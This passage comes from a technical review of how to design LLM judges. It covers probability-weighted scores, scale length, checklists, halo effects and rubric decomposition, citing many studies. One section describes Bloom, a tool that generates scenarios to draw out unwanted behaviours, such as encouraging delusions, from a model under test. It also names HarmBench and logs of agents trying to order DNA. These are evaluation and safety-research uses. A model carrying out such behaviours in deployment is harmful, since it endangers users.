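The expected score is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.6 for the first answer and 0.15 + 2.4 + 1.75 = 4.3 for the second. Both answers have the same written score, but the second, which is more complete, has a higher expected score.

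*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the single most likely one, using four judge models and two sets of answer pairs for which people's preferences were known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, using the expected score raised its accuracy on the larger set from 84% to 88%.

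Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the expected scores picked the better answer 72% of the time, which adds about 3.7 points to overall accuracy. The method is therefore most useful for ranking answers. A team that only needs to know whether an answer passes will gain less, because ties between answers don't matter for that decision.

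Small open models show similar benefits. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, with a range of judges and datasets. In most runs, expected scores matched human ratings better than the most likely scores did. Each of the five scales performed best at least once.

Asking the judge to reason before it scores can undo some of the advantage. After the model has argued for a 4, it puts nearly all the probability on "4". In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's probabilities spread over less than half as much of the scale after an explanation. Leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of expected scores by 6.5 percentage points on average, but mostly because of the smaller models; GPT-4o improved only from 87.4% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues tried just one reasoning prompt per setting, on models from 2024 or earlier. A builder who needs explanations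 for auditing can request them after the score, although they will then be justifications of a score the model has already given.

The score labels should be single tokens. Asking for decimals spoils the calculation, because a model may write "3.8" as three tokens. The probability of the first "3" then includes every score from 3.0 to 3.9, as *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains. Some providers also return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which can leave out some scores. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats the missing scores as having zero probability and rescales the rest, so that 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

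If a provider returns no probabilities, the fallback is to run the judge repeatedly and average the scores, which costs much more. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averages the results of 64 calls for each solution. The first answer in the table has scores with a standard deviation of 0.8, so 64 independent calls would estimate its expected score to within about 0.2 points 95% of the time.

An average can also hide disagreement. If half of the human raters give an answer 2 and the other half give it 5, the mean is 3.5, the same as if half gave it 3 and half gave it 4. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) therefore compares the probability the judge assigns to each rating with the share of people who chose that rating.

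### Turning pass/fail into a probability

The same method works for binary verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no":

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{yes}) + q(\text{no})}$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for each group of tokens. The paper calls the bare verdict a "one-bit degradation" of $q$ because it discards most of the information about how outputs rank. If two answers pass the completeness check with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.97, a developer can use those probabilities to decide which one to read first.

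A builder can ask a pass/fail question and still get a continuous score by using the probability the model assigns to "yes", which weakens the statistical objection to pass/fail questions. But that probability measures how strongly the model favors "yes", not how good the answer is. An answer that clearly meets the requirement, but only by a little, can get 0.99, and so can an excellent one. A graded question directly asks the judge to distinguish between them.

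### Describing each level

Husain's objection that the step from 3 to 4 is subjective has most force when the scale is bare numbers. A builder can reduce the problem by anchoring the levels, which means writing down what an answer must do to earn each one. For completeness, the shop might use these anchors:

- 1: The answer doesn't address the customer's question.
- 2: It addresses the question but doesn't make clear whether she can return the headphones.
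- 3: It makes clear that she can, but omits a cost or a deadline that affects her decision.
- 4: It includes every cost and deadline, but she has to work out at least one of them herself.
- 5: It states every cost and deadline explicitly.

The headphones answer gets a 3 because it omits the fee. The score follows from the anchors, so nobody has to debate whether the answer "feels like" a 4. This works the same way as a pass/fail definition, except that the shop has to define four boundaries instead of one.

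The levels also have to run in a single order from worst to best, and some answers don't fit any one level. For example, a reply that states the fee and both deadlines but not whether the shop accepts opened headphones fits parts of levels 2 and 5. One solution is to award points for separate conditions. Under a judge prompt in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), a response earns one point if it is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way. The result is a graded rating built from yes/no decisions.

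Evidence from human respondents suggests that labels alone have little effect. In *The Length and Verbal Labels Do Not Matter*, Cígler, Hubatka and colleagues (2024) changed the wording at the ends of a five-point scale and added or removed labels in between. This made almost no difference to validity among 1,044 respondents. However, those were short questionnaire labels, and a phrase such as "somewhat agree" gives a rater much less guidance than a sentence about missing fees.

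### Grading first and cutting later

A team can also collect graded ratings and apply a cutoff afterwards. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, does this to measure unwanted behavior in AI models. A researcher defines a behavior, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios that might provoke it, another plays them out with the model under test, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. Bloom's main metric is the "elicitation rate", the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and it can also report the average score.

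The average rating and the elicitation rate can give very different impressions. If one model scores 3 on each of 100 transcripts, and another scores 9 on 25 of them and 1 on the rest, both average 3, but their elicitation rates are 0% and 25%. For a safety team worried about serious incidents, the elicitation rate shows a difference that the average hides. But if a model's ratings rise from 2 to 6 on every transcript, its elicitation rate stays at 0%, and only the ratings show the change. Because Bloom produces the ratings first, a researcher can move the threshold to 5 or 9 without running the judge again.

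Gupta and colleagues compared the judges' scores with their own ratings of 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Forty transcripts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the team had refined the prompts by studying those two models' mistakes. Opus agreed with the human ratings most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. That suits a threshold that separates clear cases, but an unstable judge's score for a transcript near the threshold can still cross it. When the team had judges rate the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

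## Whether more scale points add information or noise

The choice between pass/fail verdicts and graded ratings depends on how much extra error a judge makes when it has more levels to choose from. Several experiments address this question, but most also changed something besides the number of levels.

### Changing the range of the scale

Li and colleagues compared ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 on six benchmarks. STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements, and MoralChoice presents moral decisions. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, SummEval contains news summaries, and MT-Bench has open-ended questions for chatbots. Twelve graduate students rated 25 items from each benchmark on all three ranges. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same. The researchers then calculated the absolute-agreement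 ICC between the average human rating and the average model rating:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Across all 150 items, agreement between human and model ratings was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. The average distance between the ratings was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the scale's length, compared with 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. But on MT-Bench, 0–10 did better than 0–5, and on STS-B, 0–100 did best.

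The middle range did worst, which fits neither side of the dispute. The 0–100 scale would have done worst if extra levels only added noise, and best if they only added information.

The experiment didn't control the number of levels. Humans and models could both give fractional scores, so a rater who used halves on the 0–5 range had 11 levels, as many as a rater who used whole numbers on the 0–10 range. The results therefore show the effect of the numerical range rather than the number of levels. They also provide no direct evidence about pass/fail verdicts, which the experiment didn't include.

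The human ratings also changed with the range. The six male students agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898). The six female students were almost as consistent on 0–10 as on 0–5, and the models were slightly more consistent with one another on 0–10 than on the other ranges. Part of the poor result for 0–10 may therefore reflect how a few people used that scale.

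The differences are also small given the amount of data. By a standard approximation, an ICC of 0.57 from 25 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.78, which includes all three MT-Bench values. Comparisons between scoring ranges are probably more precise than that because they use the same items, but 25 items can't establish which range is best for a particular task.

Li and colleagues also repeated the test with Llama 3.3 and Gemini at four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The 0–5 range came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons. But Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 range varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures. That difference of 0.080 is larger than the 0.048 between the best and worst ranges in the pooled results.

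The choice of model mattered more than the scoring range. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. In the main test, changing the range moved any model's result by at most 0.072.

The pooled figures look better than most of the individual ones because the tasks with clear answers account for most of the variation in scores. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average rating had a reliability of 0.944 across all items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. A team that judges chatbot answers or summaries should expect reliability closer to those two figures.

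In a separate test, the models rated all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks on each range, and Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale. The average ICC between a model's own scores on the three ranges was 0.958 for MoralChoice but 0.740 for MT-Bench. The models ran at a fairly random setting, so some of that inconsistency would probably appear between two runs on the same range. Even so, a team that moves from 0–5 to 0–10 can't safely double its old scores and compare them with the new ones.

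### Why exact agreement favors fewer levels

Binary verdicts often match human labels more closely than graded ratings do. CHARM-100, a test set from Rao and Callison-Burch, seems to be a clear example. It contains 100 short chatbot conversations and six criteria, one of them binary, four graded and one with unordered categories. A language model wrote the conversations and the reference labels. Some answers combine strengths and weaknesses, such as natural wording and a factual error, to expose judges that rely on an overall impression.

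Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label in 87% of cases on factual accuracy, the binary criterion. On the four graded criteria (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched in only 38% to 58% of cases, though most misses were by a single level.

Much of the gap in agreement between pass/fail and five-point scales can come from the number of labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing matches half the time, but with five it matches only a fifth of the time. More levels also create more boundaries that a small error can cross.

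Suppose people rate 100 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with 20 answers at each level. A judge gives the same rating for half the answers at each level and misses by one level on the rest, with its errors at levels 2, 3 and 4 split evenly between too high and too low. The shop then counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a pass. Only 10 answers end up on different sides of that line, five that people rated 3 and the judge rated 4, and five the other way round. The same ratings now look very different:

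| Measure | Five levels | Converted to pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 90% |
| Plain kappa | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The judge is no more accurate in one column than in the other. Pass/fail scores higher on exact agreement and plain kappa, while the five-level scale scores higher on weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses.

The ranking of criteria in CHARM-100 also depends on the measure of agreement. Factual accuracy, the binary criterion, had the highest exact agreement, but its plain kappa of 0.642 was lower than the weighted kappa of 0.719 for naturalness. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to rank the formats on this evidence. The two forms of kappa aren't directly comparable, and with only one binary criterion, the data can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the question. Factual errors may be easier to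 recognize than a lack of helpfulness.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may be due to disputable reference labels. A second annotation pass over 50 of the conversations agreed with the original labels with an average kappa of 0.69.

A judge with high exact agreement can also be very poor at detecting one category. On response length, the criterion with unordered categories, the judge matched 81% of the labels but found only 14% of the answers labeled too long, compared with 70% of those labeled too short. In its graded ratings, the judge used the ends of the scale too often. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that coarser scales may partly help with this. Reporting how often a judge comes within one level gives a fairer picture of its errors but doesn't reduce them.

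### How many levels a judge can tell apart

An older experiment suggests that some judges can't make good use of ten levels. *ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2024) tested AI assistants that answer questions about meetings using the transcripts. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer and rated it from 1 to 10, following a rubric that described every level. One of the researchers rated 390 of the responses with the same rubric. Crowd workers also used it to rate these responses, giving ten ratings for each.

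GPT-4's ratings had a high correlation (0.82) with the researcher's. But when Thonet and colleagues grouped the responses by the researcher's score, GPT-4's average ratings fell into only three clusters, corresponding to researcher scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. GPT-4 gave nearly the same average ratings to responses the researcher considered slightly above average as to those the researcher considered perfect, even though the rubric described the difference.

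The crowd workers' average ratings rose more steadily with the researcher's, so the ten levels did correspond to differences people could see. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, though, because its scores came from a single judge. If ten people each use only a few favorite scores, but at different points on the scale, their average still rises smoothly.

The clusters appear in averages over many responses, so they suggest that GPT-4 used the scale unevenly, but they don't show that its individual ratings were especially noisy. Uneven use is a much bigger problem for a team comparing good systems, whose answers may all fall in the top cluster, than for a team that only wants to find bad answers.

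The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so it is weak evidence of how many levels current judges can distinguish, but it still influences how people design judges. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites it as the reason for using a scale of 0, 1 and 2 to compare three systems on 32 questions about a series of meetings. The judge and a human rater agreed on the best system but ordered the other two differently. A short scale therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, although we can't tell much about why they disagreed from 32 questions and one human rater.

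Even if the three clusters are real, they don't support pass/fail verdicts, because a single pass mark would merge two groups that GPT-4 could tell apart. They also don't show that a judge offered only three levels would set the same boundaries.

The judges in *JudgeSense* used most of a five-point scale, but that doesn't show that the extra points added information, because a judge can give different scores to responses of equal quality.

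### Checklists change two things at once

Two studies report large gains after replacing broad ratings with checklists. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided qualities such as fluency into narrower aspects and wrote yes/no questions about them, for example whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added variations and removed unsuitable or repeated questions. For summaries, the checklist had about 25 questions per quality, and the score was the share answered "yes".

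Lee and colleagues compared this method with the 1-to-5 ratings of G-EVAL, using 12 models as judges. They measured agreement between judges with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The large models in the table are Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B:

| Measure | 1-to-5 ratings | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all 12 judges, summaries | 0.19 | 0.48 |
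| Agreement among all 12 judges, dialogue | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Agreement among the three large models, summaries | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Average correlation of those three with human ratings, summaries | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The large models agreed with one another far more often when they used the checklist, but their scores were only slightly closer to people's. Part of the increase in agreement between models may come from the measure, Fleiss' kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements and so puts 1-to-5 ratings at a disadvantage.

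The gains also varied by judge. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's went from 0.51 to 0.52. On dialogue, Mistral Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47. In SEEval, another graded method, the judge writes a short explanation before giving its rating. With it, the three large models reached 0.61 agreement on dialogue, close to the checklist's 0.67.

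CheckEval changed the format from five levels to two, but it also replaced one broad question with many narrow ones. Isolating the effect of the format would require two more conditions, one with a single broad pass/fail question and one with a graded rating for every narrow question. Lee and colleagues report that the increase in agreement isn't due only to the binary format.

A checklist of 25 yes/no questions can produce 26 different total scores, compared with five for a whole-number rating from 1 to 5. So even a clear win for the checklist wouldn't show that a score with fewer levels is better. It could just as well mean that many small observations contain more information than one large one.

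An example from CheckEval shows what the narrower questions add. In a conversation about concerts, one speaker mentions a performance so bad that it led to lawsuits, and the chatbot replies that it has heard of this and thinks "it was really cool". The reply gets a "yes" on seven of eight questions about naturalness, for a score of 0.88. The only "no" is on whether each sentence relates directly to the topic. G-EVAL gave the reply 2 out of 5 with no explanation, while people gave it the highest score for naturalness.

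Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions have limits. If the first half of a long text is clear and the second half is confusing, a single answer to "Is the text clear?" can't record both. A builder could ask about each half separately, which makes the checklist longer, or use a graded rating for the whole text.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found an even larger increase in agreement. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, so it has no answer key. LLM judges first scored each answer on several abstract qualities, using a continuous scale, and the rank correlation between judges was only 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.82 when Jeong had a model write five to eight specific criteria for each question and froze them before any judging began.

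For a question about whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease, the checklist requires the answer to mention a particular biological target, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, and avoid claiming that any has been proven to work. A judge can check the text for each of these, whereas a request to rate the answer's "grounding" leaves that term open to interpretation.

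The judge chooses between "met", "partial" and "not met", worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, so this isn't a test of binary verdicts. Jeong attributes the increase mainly to freezing the checklist, which ensures that every judge applies the same criteria. The experiment changed the number of levels, the subject of each criterion and the freezing at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

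### Agreement between judges can repeat the same mistake

Neither large increase in agreement is evidence that accuracy rose by as much, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Suppose the shop's checklist mistakenly says that refunds take ten working days instead of seven. Every judge that follows the checklist will fail a chatbot answer that correctly says seven.

A written checklist makes such shared errors more likely when nobody has checked its contents. In OpenBioRQ, a model drafted the criteria with a model-written reference answer as context. LLM judges rated about 74% of the citations in a sample of those reference answers as not supporting the claims attached to them. Jeong therefore didn't treat the citations as correct when scoring answers. But a mistake elsewhere in the reference answer could still lead to a flawed criterion, which would remain once the checklist was frozen.

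Elsewhere in the same paper, two LLM judges from different companies checked whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.755, but a preliminary comparison with human verdicts produced kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51. The people weren't medical experts, so some of the mistakes may have been theirs. Still, the agreement between the models doesn't establish which verdicts were right, and Jeong has left the comparison with experts for later work.

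CheckEval has somewhat better evidence of validity because it compares the scores with human ratings throughout. Three people also applied the checklist to 20 summaries. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with the three large models' scores and 0.69 with the original human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. Human checklist scores and human ratings therefore also ordered the summaries somewhat differently, which makes it harder to say which should be the standard.

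### An experiment that would isolate the format

To test whether extra levels help, a researcher should change only the verdict format and keep the criterion, the outputs and the judge the same. Instacart came close to this when it compared binary verdicts with ratings from 1 to 10, but it published no figures. *JudgeMoE* compared five scales, but the shortest had three points, so it didn't include pass/fail verdicts.

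The test should use outputs whose differences are already known. Human labels are a less neutral standard because they have their own format. If people rate answers from 1 to 5 and the judge passes or fails them, comparing the two requires a cutoff, and the result may depend on which cutoff is chosen.

The shop could start with 100 chatbot answers that explicitly state every cost and deadline. It would then make three worse copies of each:

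- In one copy, the customer has to work out the last day for returns herself.
- In another, the answer leaves out the 10% fee.
- In the last, it doesn't make clear whether she can return the headphones at all.

The judge would assess all 400 answers for completeness using both a pass/fail question and a five-point scale. The instructions would otherwise be the same, including whether the judge is asked to explain its verdict. Repeating each assessment several times would show how much of the variation comes from the judge giving different verdicts on the same answer.

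For each type of change, the shop could then calculate a standardized difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{original}} - \bar{x}_{\text{altered}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average verdicts, and $s$ is the typical standard deviation of the verdicts within each group. The number of answers needed to detect a difference is proportional to $1/d^2$, so we can use $d$ to compare how well a pass rate and an average rating detect it.

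Suppose the judge passes 70% of the original answers and 60% of the altered ones. The standard deviation is about 0.47, which gives a $d$ of 0.21. On the five-point scale, the averages are 3.9 and 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so $d$ is 0.27. Pass/fail verdicts would then require about 1.7 times as many answers as the ratings. But if the ratings were more erratic, with a standard deviation of 1.5, their $d$ would fall to 0.20, and pass/fail verdicts would require about 10% fewer answers.

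The three kinds of copy are necessary because the result depends on where the pass mark lies. An answer that makes the customer work out the return date still contains what she needs, so it should pass. A perfect pass/fail judge would pass both that copy and the original, while a good graded judge would give the copy a 4 and the original a 5. Leaving out the fee should turn a pass into a fail, which either kind of judge could detect. Averaging over all the changes would hide this difference.

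The shop could also record the probability that the judge assigns to "pass". If this probability separates the original answers from the altered ones much better than the written verdict does, the pass/fail question may be adequate, and most of the information loss comes from reducing the reply to a single word.

The results would apply only to that judge and criterion, so the shop would have to repeat the test for another criterion, such as tone, or after changing the model. With two formats and five repetitions, each test takes 4,000 judging calls.

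## One judge for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

The shop's judge can apply its four criteria in one call or four. Anthropic has recommended both. In June 2025, *How we built our multi-agent research system* described how Anthropic evaluated a tool that searches the web and writes reports. A judge rated each report on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The developers tried several judges for different components, but a single call with a single prompt was the most consistent and agreed best with people. That call returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass/fail grade.

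Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating agents suggests writing a clear rubric for each dimension and giving each rubric to an isolated judge. The guide says only that isolated judges can help, and neither document includes figures for this choice. The earlier advice comes from one product, where the single call worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets. For such questions, the judge mainly has to check whether the answer is correct, so separating the criteria gains little.

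### What separate calls can prevent

The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. In a single call, the judge writes its verdicts one after another, and each becomes part of the context for the next. Separate calls keep earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, but each judge still reads the whole answer, so some halo effect can remain.

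A judge can also confuse the criteria with one another. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) gives this as a reason to use separate calls when a model rates how relevant a passage is to a search query. Its method uses four calls to grade the passage from 0 to 3, one each for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit. A fifth call takes the query, the passage and those four grades, and returns an overall grade.

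Anyone who doubts the overall grade can check the four criterion grades behind it. For a query about whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked, a passage about overcooked lobster tails got 2 for topicality but only 1 for exactness. The passage never mentions size, which fits the lower grade.

With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the method ranked search systems almost exactly as human grades did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But only 39% of its individual grades matched the human grade, and of those that were off by two levels or more, 92% were too high.

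The method helped small models most. On one set of queries from 2020, the rank correlation for FLAN-T5-large, an even smaller model, was 0.880 when the prompt asked for a single relevance grade and 0.965 with this method. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose only from 0.986 to 0.988. But asking narrower questions may explain the gain just as well as making separate calls. On the main test set, Llama 3 8B ranked the systems equally well using only its topicality grades as using those for all four criteria.

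With a separate judge for each criterion, the shop can rewrite its completeness criterion and rerun only that judge. In a whole-rubric prompt, changing one criterion can affect the verdicts on the others. Separate calls and a single call that returns a verdict on each criterion both show which criterion an answer failed, while a single overall score does not.

### Criteria that depend on one another

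Suppose the chatbot tells the customer that the fee is 5% instead of 10%. The answer fails accuracy. A separate judge for completeness may fail it too, because the customer still doesn't know the correct fee, and a policy compliance judge may fail it for promising a discount that the shop's rules forbid. If all three fail it, this one mistake lowers the score to 1/9, or 0.11, with the earlier weights (3 each for accuracy and policy compliance, 2 for completeness and 1 for tone).

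In a single call, the shop can instruct the judge to count each fault once, under the criterion it fits best. The answer then fails only accuracy and scores 6/9, or 0.67. The shop could get the same result from separate calls by defining the criteria more narrowly. For example, completeness could require the answer to mention a fee, even if the amount is wrong.

Conditional criteria are harder to split between judges. Suppose one criterion is whether the chatbot refused the return correctly, and another is whether it explained any refusal. If the reply is ambiguous, one judge may treat it as a refusal and the other as an acceptance, so their verdicts contradict each other. A judge that scores both in one call can also be inconsistent, but it has its first verdict available when it writes the second.

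### How researchers measure halo

Good essays tend to be good in several respects, so their ratings on different criteria correlate even when the judge assesses each criterion perfectly. Researchers therefore can't measure halo from these correlations alone. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) instead estimates the expected rating and examines how far the actual rating differs from it.

The expected ratings come from a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. In its usual form, it describes how likely a judge is to choose one point on the scale over the point below:

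$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_i - \alpha_j - \delta_c - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of essay $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of criterion $c$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$. The fitted model gives an expected rating $E$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every judgment. The standardized residual of an actual rating $x$ is

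$$z = \frac{x - E}{s}$$

Halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. With five criteria there are ten pairs, so Sunkavalli averages ten correlations for each judge.

Suppose the shop's judge rates accuracy and tone from 1 to 5. Based on an answer's overall quality and the judge's usual strictness, the model predicts 3.4 for accuracy and 4.1 for tone. The judge gives 4 and 5, so the residuals are 0.6 and 0.9. If the two ratings are usually both above or both below their predictions, the residuals correlate, and the judge shows halo.

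The measure can't detect a bias that all the judges share. The model estimates quality from all the raters' scores, so if a warm apology raises every judge's score, the model counts that increase as real quality.

Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. The models' halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human graders averaged only 0.15 on a different set of essays, in English, which suggested that the models were worse.

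That comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli ran another 7,700 judging calls on the English essays with the criteria the human raters had used. The result reversed, and the judges' median halo was lower than both human raters' on each of the two sets of essays. It was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher human figure on either set.

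Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second test was added only after the result of the first was known. The halo values also depend heavily on whose ratings go into the model. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human ratings alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included the LLM judges' ratings. The blind spot may explain this, because impressions that the human raters shared, but the LLM judges did not, would count as quality in the first fit and as halo in the second. For now, there is no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people.

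Separate calls seem to reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges grade the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each criterion. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test wasn't part of the registered plan, and it measured halo rather than accuracy.

Less halo doesn't necessarily make the total score more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a halo of 0.15 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had 0.49, but their total scores correlated about equally with the human totals (0.51 and 0.50). Halo matters more to a team that wants to know which criterion needs work, because it makes an answer's strengths and weaknesses look more alike than they are.

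### RAND's comparison of five methods

The research organization RAND tested whether more elaborate judging improves accuracy. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: one call contains the whole rubric and returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding concrete rules, examples and a persona for the judge.
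- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call and answers 0 or 1, and software adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and the score is a weighted sum.
- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy repeatedly changes the prompt to reduce the judge's error on practice answers.

They used four benchmarks that experts had graded. PERSUADE has 235 essays by school students, graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests, and its reference score is how many of three people decided that the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, graded from 0 to 6.

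Dev and colleagues tried decomposition on the first two benchmarks and item lists on the other two. In each cell below, the first number is the normalized mean absolute error with the single rubric and the second is the error after splitting it up:

| Judge | HarmBench, decomposed | PERSUADE, decomposed | BioTAQ, item list | TwistDNA, item list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
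| GPT-4o | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller models on BioTAQ. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can handle them together. This result fits the pattern Farzi and Dietz found, but it comes from only 48 answers. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is clearly more than sampling error. For GPT-4.1, the 95% intervals of the two methods overlap almost completely.

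The other two methods mostly did no better than the single rubric, and sometimes did much worse. On HarmBench, metaprompting raised every judge's error above 0.43. Prompt optimization raised GPT-4o's error on PERSUADE from 0.119 to 0.333. On TwistDNA, it left four of the five judges with the same error, 0.188, although their errors had differed before. This suggests that the new prompt pushed them towards the same scores, which would be a fault of that prompt rather than of optimization in general.

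Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and item lists only for small models or long lists of criteria. They also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with a few non-experts. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower on the essays and about the same on BioTAQ, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

The evidence against splitting a rubric is weaker than it looks in the table. On HarmBench and PERSUADE, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the subcriteria, and the person who reviewed them changed nothing. An algorithm then fitted the weights to 85 synthetic answers. GPT-4.1 had written each answer to deserve a particular score, and an answer was kept only if o4-mini agreed with its score. Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted to these answers. Criteria written by an expert, with weights based on real answers, might have done better.

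Splitting up the rubric also suits some tasks better than others. The HarmBench graders answered one question, whether the model had complied with a harmful request. Adding up nine subcriteria can give a middling score to a reply that people would call a refusal. On PERSUADE, the experts gave each essay one overall grade, as does a judge using the single rubric.

BioTAQ is the fairest test of separate calls, because both methods used the experts' own items. But its single call returned only a total, so it doesn't test a single call that returns a verdict on each item. All five judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because they cost more, are slower and are harder to reproduce.

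### The same criteria, judged together and separately

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares whole-rubric and per-criterion judging more directly. The paper is mainly about decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. A decision model reads the whole rubric in one request, so Rao and Callison-Burch ran ordinary LLM judges both that way and one criterion at a time.

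The judges were three inexpensive models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They assessed 1,021 outputs from seven public benchmarks, divided into nine test sets. Two of these, the HealthBench replies and a set of students' chemistry answers, had binary criteria. The other seven, which included essays, chatbot dialogues and answers to everyday questions, mostly had graded ones.

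Rao and Callison-Burch compared 5,003 verdicts from each judge in each mode with human labels. Both modes used the same criterion wording, option order and model settings. The whole-rubric call returned a separate verdict and explanation for each criterion, unlike RAND's single rubric.

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, per-criterion | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost, whole-rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
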